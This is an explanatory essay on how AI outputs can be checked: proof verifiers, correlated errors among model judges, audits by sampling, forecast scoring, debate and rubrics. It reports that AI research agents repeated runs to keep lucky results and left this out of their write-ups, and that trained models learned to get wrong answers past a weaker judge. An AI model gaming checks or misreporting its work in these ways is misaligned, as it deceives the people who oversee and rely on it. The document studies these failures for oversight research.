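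Some graders repeated a faulty step as if it were valid. Others filled in a missing argument themselves and then gave the proof credit for it. One instruction used this second tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining twelve judgments from eight instructions raised the smaller models' scores by up to 9 points, and some then matched the frontier models. So checking olympiad proofs doesn't necessarily require the largest models, although it may take several judgments from a smaller model to replace one from a larger model.

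OSVerify, released in October 2026, instead separates finding errors from confirming them. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that it is easier to confirm a suspected error than to find one. A proposer looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces, with the full text always available. A validator considers each suspected error separately and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a chosen threshold.

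A lower threshold catches more wrong solutions but also rejects more correct ones. Nie and colleagues allowed OSVerify to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions, because a lost discovery may be costly, and measured how many wrong ones it caught. They compared it with a model that judged the whole solution 16 times:

| Test set | Wrong / correct solutions | Repeated judging | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
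|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 58 / 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 / 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 59 / 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. But they chose the thresholds using the same solutions they report results for, so performance on new solutions would probably be somewhat worse.

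On the First Proof problems, the untrained version passed 42% of the wrong proofs. If 10 of 1,000 candidate proofs were correct, experts would still have about 425 to read, nearly all of them wrong. This saves them more than half the work, but a pass is weak evidence that a particular proof is right.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. It reported a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. OSVerify found an error in the draft after twelve rounds of checks by other AI systems had found nothing wrong. These cases show that OSVerify can find subtle mistakes, but they don't measure how often it passes a proof that contains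 one.

### The price of strictness

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested a stricter grader on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first round, 10 of which were invalid. The grader tries to write out every step in more detail instead of looking for errors. It must find a proof or a precise source for each outside result, and it accepts the whole proof only if every step passes.

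An ordinary AI grader caught about 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The ones it missed presented false mathematics from unfamiliar areas in a rigorous style. The strict grader caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One objection was that the proof divided by an entry that could be zero. The problem's wording allowed zero entries, but specialists assume such entries are positive.

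A plain sentence-by-sentence check accepted 9 of the 11 valid proofs and caught 9 of the 10 invalid ones, so its total of 18 correct out of 21 matched the strict grader's. Which is better depends on whether a false alarm does more harm than a missed error. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to show that the strict grader catches nearly all invalid proofs, because a grader that accepted 26% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all ten.

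Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps. But the proofs and experts' comments on them were already online, and Sun suspects the model had learned from them. A checker's score on public material may therefore partly reflect what it remembers from training.

### How accepted errors accumulate

A small error rate matters more when later work builds on what a checker has accepted. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several AI workers prove small statements in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI checker judges each proof, and if it accepts the proof, the statement becomes a "fact" that any worker can use without proving it again. In the largest run, seven workers produced 3,157 facts in about five days. The final theorem, about abstract structures called matroids, depends on 664 of them, in chains up to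 54 facts long.

If each accepted fact had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among the 664 would be 1 − 0.999^664, or about 48.5%. To bring this down to 5%, the checker could let through only about one wrong fact in 13,000. (Liu's notes count 499 necessary facts instead of 664, which would lower the 48.5% to 39%.)

The result held up better than this calculation might suggest. When the human authors checked the finished paper, they found one lemma that Danus had treated as proved without a valid argument. The lemma was true, and a short proof of it existed elsewhere. They also noticed that Danus had declared the task finished after solving a version that allowed fractions, although the problem required whole numbers. This mismatch with the problem would have remained even if every fact had been correct.

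Liu and colleagues attribute the checker's performance to its isolation. They write that telling a model to check its own work helps only a little, so a fresh copy of the checker, with no memory of earlier submissions, judges each one. It receives the statement, the proof and the cited facts, but not the reasoning the worker used to reach the proof. They also instruct it to go through the proof step by step and confirm that each cited theorem exists and applies.

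Danus's checker made only a handful of known wrong acceptances across six projects, mostly because of errors in published papers that the proofs cited. In one project, a paper's faulty definition forced Danus to withdraw 23 facts. People found these errors by reading finished manuscripts, so a wrong fact among the roughly 2,500 that the matroid theorem didn't use could easily have gone unnoticed. The checker's true error rate is therefore unknown.

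### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. If two checkers each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1% of them. But if the second accepts 60% of the wrong outputs that the first accepted, both will accept 6%.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Using the best model from each of two companies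 therefore gives less protection against shared mistakes than it seems to.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. Weaker models got inflated scores because the grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading, and unwritten conventions like the one that misled Sun's strict grader. Models may also share weaknesses with people. Park and colleagues found that models, like human readers, notice omissions much less reliably than contradictions.

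Models may also favour their own answers when grading. On one benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower.

Much of this apparent favouritism comes from uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure how to judge other answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of reading questions, a Llama model voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than for the replacements. Across their experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the earlier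 findings remained statistically significant. A judge from another company would remove any remaining favouritism, but it may be just as unsure about hard questions.

### When outputs are selected to pass

Developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on outputs that were not produced to pass it. That accuracy can fall when a system revises its outputs until they pass, as Danus's workers do, or trains on the checker's verdicts.

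Suppose a checker detects every algebra slip but never detects a misquoted theorem. If 900 of 1,000 wrong proofs contain algebra slips and the other 100 misquote a theorem, its false acceptance rate is 10%. Now suppose the writers revise every rejected proof until it passes, and some never find a correct argument. The wrong proofs that remain contain no algebra slips and all misquote a theorem, so the checker accepts every one, although its false acceptance rate on the original 1,000 is still 10%.

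Real checkers have less clear-cut blind spots, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Wu and colleagues saw it when models revised code to pass AI-written tests, and Kirchner and colleagues saw it when they trained a prover to get wrong solutions accepted. As with hidden tests for code, developers can reduce the problem by keeping a separate checker out of the revision loop and measuring error rates on the final outputs.

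### Auditing a checker by sampling

Auditors can measure a checker's current error rate by carefully examining a random sample of the outputs it accepts. By the rule of three used for software tests, about 300 checks without an error (exactly 299) show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. If the auditors find one error, they need 473 checks in total for the same conclusion, and if they find two, 628.

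The sample has to come from the outputs people use, after any revision or selection, and auditors need a new one when the model or the kind of task changes. If auditors catch only 60% of errors, they need 498 checks that find no error instead of 299. First Proof spent a day and a half of expert time on each research proof. At that rate, even 299 checks would take about 450 days of work.

Auditors can also plant errors, as Huang and colleagues did, and count how many the checker accepts. This measures the false acceptance rate and takes less work, because the auditors already know which outputs are wrong. But planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, so this method works best alongside a random sample of real outputs.

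Sampling gives an average error rate, which is useful for a company that handles thousands of separate answers and can tolerate a few mistakes, but much less useful for a long chain of reasoning. With a 1% error rate, about six or seven of the 664 facts behind the matroid theorem would be wrong. Showing that the checker's error rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 checks without an error, more than four times the number of facts in the proof. If exactly one of the 664 facts were wrong, auditors would have to check 631 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well check them all. The mathematicians who worked with Danus read the finished papers in full, which typically took a week or two for results that Danus had produced in a day or two.

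## Business strategy and open-ended advice: how much can be checked

A mathematician can usually check a proof by reading it in full, but a shopkeeper can't tell from reading an AI system's advice, say to stock more cooking oil, whether following it will be profitable. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested such advice by its results among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and compared their revenues and profits over five months with those of the other owners.

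The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect. If the two groups were equal in size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for earlier results. It could have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

The average also hid a difference between businesses. Those that were doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The trial therefore tested the owners' choices as well as the assistant's suggestions. The same list of ten ideas may help an owner who can pick out the two good ones and harm an owner who can't.

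An individual owner couldn't tell whether the advice had helped her. If her profits rose by 10%, the cause might have been the advice, a good harvest or a rival's closure, and she couldn't know what the shop would have earned without the advice. The trial gives the owner of a struggling shop a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show which suggestions she should ignore.

Evidence from elsewhere doesn't settle the matter. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, describes scattered studies of separate outcomes, such as idea quality and overconfidence, with both positive and negative effects. Trials also go out of date. Companies have since replaced GPT-4 with stronger models, and we can't infer from the Kenyan results how owners would fare with the newer ones.

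### A memo that recommends buying a competitor

A reader who can't test a piece of advice as a whole can still test parts of it. Suppose an AI system advises a bakery chain to buy a rival called Hollis for $12 million. The chain earns $4 million a year, owes $2 million and would borrow the whole price. Its owners want every investment to return at least 10% a year, which here means $1.2 million. The memo contains six kinds of statement:

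| Statement | Kind | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Hollis made a profit of $1 million last year | Fact with a source | Open the audited accounts |
| The price is 12 times that profit | Arithmetic | Redo the division |
| Total debt will stay below three times total profit, as the bank requires | Constraint | Compare 14 / 5 = 2.8 with the limit |
| Hollis has a 70% chance of renewing a supermarket contract that brings in half its profit | Forecast | Wait for the decision, and look at the forecaster's record |
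| Combining deliveries will save $600,000 a year | Causal claim | Try it on one route, or study similar mergers |
| The return justifies the added debt and the loss of 30 jobs | Value judgment | None that settles it; the owners have to decide |

An accountant could check the first three in an hour, and a program could check the debt limit automatically. All three could be right and the purchase could still be a mistake. The expected profit from Hollis is last year's $1 million, minus $150,000 for the 30% chance of losing $500,000, plus the $600,000 in savings. That comes to $1.45 million, a return of 12.1%. Without the savings, the expected profit is $850,000, a return of 7.1%.

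The recommendation therefore depends mainly on the savings, which have to reach at least $350,000 a year. The forecast matters much less, because with the full savings the purchase would meet the target even if the chance of renewal were as low as 20%. The target is a value judgment, and if the owners wanted 13% instead of 10%, the same figures would count against buying.

A reader short of time should start with the savings, although the accounts are easier to check. Even after the purchase, the savings will be hard to confirm. Delivery costs might fall by $600,000 because fuel got cheaper, and the company can't observe what they would have been if it hadn't bought Hollis. The two firms could share vans on one route for three months before the sale. This would provide real evidence, but only about that route, and Hollis might refuse.

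The memo also leaves out other uses for $12 million, such as opening new bakeries, and checking its six statements would not reveal the omission. A well-argued paragraph about the 30 jobs cannot settle whether the purchase is worth them either. Such paragraphs can satisfy readers too easily, as Park and colleagues found with flawed moral reasoning.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known, most commonly with the Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives Hollis a 70% chance of renewal scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it renews and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

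If such events happen 70% of the time, this forecaster will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who says 90% about the same events will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. People therefore score best on average by stating the probability they believe.

It takes many forecasts to establish a record. Suppose a vendor says its AI adviser calls 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but the true figure is 60%. A tester wants an 80% chance of exposing this and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting the vendor's figure if it is true. The number of resolved questions needed is

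(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 170

A bakery chain that gets ten checkable forecasts a year would need 17 years to collect about 170. Forecasts accumulate much faster in benchmarks and tournaments, where results show that AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters.

In October 2025, superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. By July 2026, the institute could no longer statistically distinguish the best AI systems from skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier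 that models couldn't compete.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the AI systems answered different questions from the humans, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

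It doesn't apply to the tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. The choice of bots still matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

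A good record is a reason to trust the forecaster, but it doesn't make the 70% for Hollis checkable. The record also comes from questions with public answers, whereas the supermarket's decision may depend on a private conversation between two managers.

### Two models argue before a judge

When no document or record settles a claim, a reader can at least consider the arguments against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to provide those arguments. Two systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave more true and useful information, and each system is trained to win.

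"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument, not weigh everything that anyone could say about Alaska and Bali. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

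Irving and colleagues show how this could work with a count too long for the judge to do. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure, so she splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the count of two, and after two more splits Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. To see that she is wrong, the judge only needs to know that 15 = 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a count up to a million takes about 20 rounds.

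With perfect play, a judge who can do only manageable computations could settle every problem in a class called PSPACE this way. That class includes all problems whose answers can be checked with a short certificate, such as Cole's factors, and is thought to include many more. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and trained models don't play perfectly.

The argument about primes always ends in a number that the judge can test. A debate about the bakery memo could also end in something checkable. For example, a critic might point out that the savings assume Hollis will close its depot, although the lease runs until 2031, and a director can read the lease. But if the dispute is over whether Hollis's drivers will accept new routes, the debate will end in another forecast.

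### What happened when people judged debates

Four experiments measured whether debate helps human judges. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could quote from the story. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covered claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered little-known scientific and technological developments. Every question had two possible answers, and each experiment also tested a single adviser, who argued for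 the wrong answer half the time.

| Experiment | Correct after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% with a single adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 60% without debate |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1%, up from 63.2% | 60.0% with a single adviser, down from 61.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8% with a single adviser, down from 51.3% |

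Debate did better in every experiment, but the highest accuracies come from the two in which the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Some of the benefit there probably came from the debaters finding the right passage. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, about half of the judges held a false belief about the topic at the start, by design, which explains why the judges' first answers were worse than guessing. Debate corrected many of them, but accuracy after debate was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

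A director who hears one AI adviser is in the same position as the judges who heard only one. In the two most recent experiments, judges were no more accurate after hearing a single adviser, which was wrong half the time. A business adviser that is usually right would do less harm, but the director would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found that debate had no advantage over using GPT-4 as a single adviser. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' mistakes came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so how well debate protects a judge depends on how well the honest debater argues.

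### Debate with AI judges

Companies would like AI models to judge too, because people are slow and expensive, but the results are less encouraging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Most of the weaker AI judges didn't gain nearly as much as people did, and adding more of them to a panel didn't help significantly.

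Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the reason. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, cutting the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those three, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

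Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a company could ask a second model for one critique of the bakery memo and skip the rest of the debate.

The critic may matter more when developers use the judge's verdicts for training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and used a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

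In early runs, however, the critic learned to sway the judge with long critiques, and it soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such limits.

The models could also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify. This raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. For the memo, the models might narrow their disagreement to whether the depot can close, which the directors could check by reading the lease.

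### Grading against a rubric

Experts can also decide in advance what a good answer must contain, as doctors did for HealthBench. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI graded models on tasks from their own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The study covered six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

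A rubric is good at catching omissions, which readers and debaters often miss. If one criterion for the bakery memo is "compares the purchase with at least two other uses of the money", the memo loses points for leaving out the comparison, and the grader doesn't have to think of it while reading. But the rubric's writers can't anticipate everything. Nobody would write a criterion about the depot's lease without already knowing about the lease, whereas a critic could find it.

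A memo could also score highly by comparing three options, giving a probability for every forecast and testing its conclusion against lower savings, yet still recommend a purchase that loses money. The rubric would measure whether the memo was thorough, because the experts who wrote the rubric don't know whether the purchase will pay off either.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Debate and rubrics are useful only if people can judge an answer more easily than they can produce it. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues that this is true of many tasks. A sudoku, for example, takes minutes to solve and seconds to check. Preparing an answer key or a set of tests beforehand makes checking even easier. Wei expects AI to master easily checked tasks first, because developers can train on them. He accepts that some work is harder to check than to produce, since checking the facts in a dubious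 essay can take longer than writing it.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, went further in 2022, arguing that in practically every field of research and development, evaluating work is much easier than doing it.

Later that year, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gave a counterexample to the general idea. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. He thinks people believe judging is easier because they have in mind problems like sudoku, which computer scientists group together because their answers are easy to check.

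Wentworth is right that no general law makes judging work easier than producing it. But in his example, the writer can pick an easy program while the judge must handle any program. A judge who may reject programs can require a proof that each one stops, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. The judge will then also reject good programs whose writers can't supply a proof, which may be acceptable for software. A company's board, however, can't require proof of the savings from every merger, because it would then never approve one.

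Irving, Christiano and Amodei give the example of a program that plays Go far better than any person. Only a player of similar strength can directly judge a move it recommends. They propose letting two strong programs play on from that position until the game ends, when a novice can count the score. A company can't check a strategy this way, because it can't play out the next five years of the bakery market before it decides.

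For the memo, the answer depends on whether the judge wants to reject the argument or confirm the advice. Someone who finds the lease can reject the argument for the savings in minutes, far faster than anyone could write a better plan. But while writing "buy Hollis" takes a second, evidence that the purchase is wise takes years to arrive and may never be conclusive.

### AI agents that did AI research

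Two studies from 2026 tested AI systems on AI research, where Christiano's argument should apply. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

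Anyone who read only the write-ups would have thought better of both models' work. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckier results, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Even if a method is useless, the best of five runs will beat the average by about 1.2 standard deviations, so keeping the best run can look like progress. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both also presented methods as new when they owed much to existing work. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

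The researchers could still expose the problem without inventing a better method, because they had a clear measure of performance, a human result for comparison, and records of what the models had done. Someone who received only a polished report would have had none of these.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no single score to improve. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. They scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed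 in much the same ways.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents reported their failures openly, but didn't respond well to them. Their AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When a more lenient outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

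This seems to be only weak support for Christiano. The AI reviewer recognised bad research that the agents couldn't turn into good research, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Two papers are also a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the researchers acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate its own development.

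Reliably accepting good research is harder. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on roughly one decision in four, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. The judges in Kirgis and colleagues' study were more dependable because, although their reviews took days, they had already spent months researching the same questions.

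The bakery's directors have no such advantage, because nobody else has bought Hollis and can tell them how it went. They can send the memo back the same afternoon if they find the lease. If they find nothing wrong with the memo, they still have to decide how much to believe in the savings.
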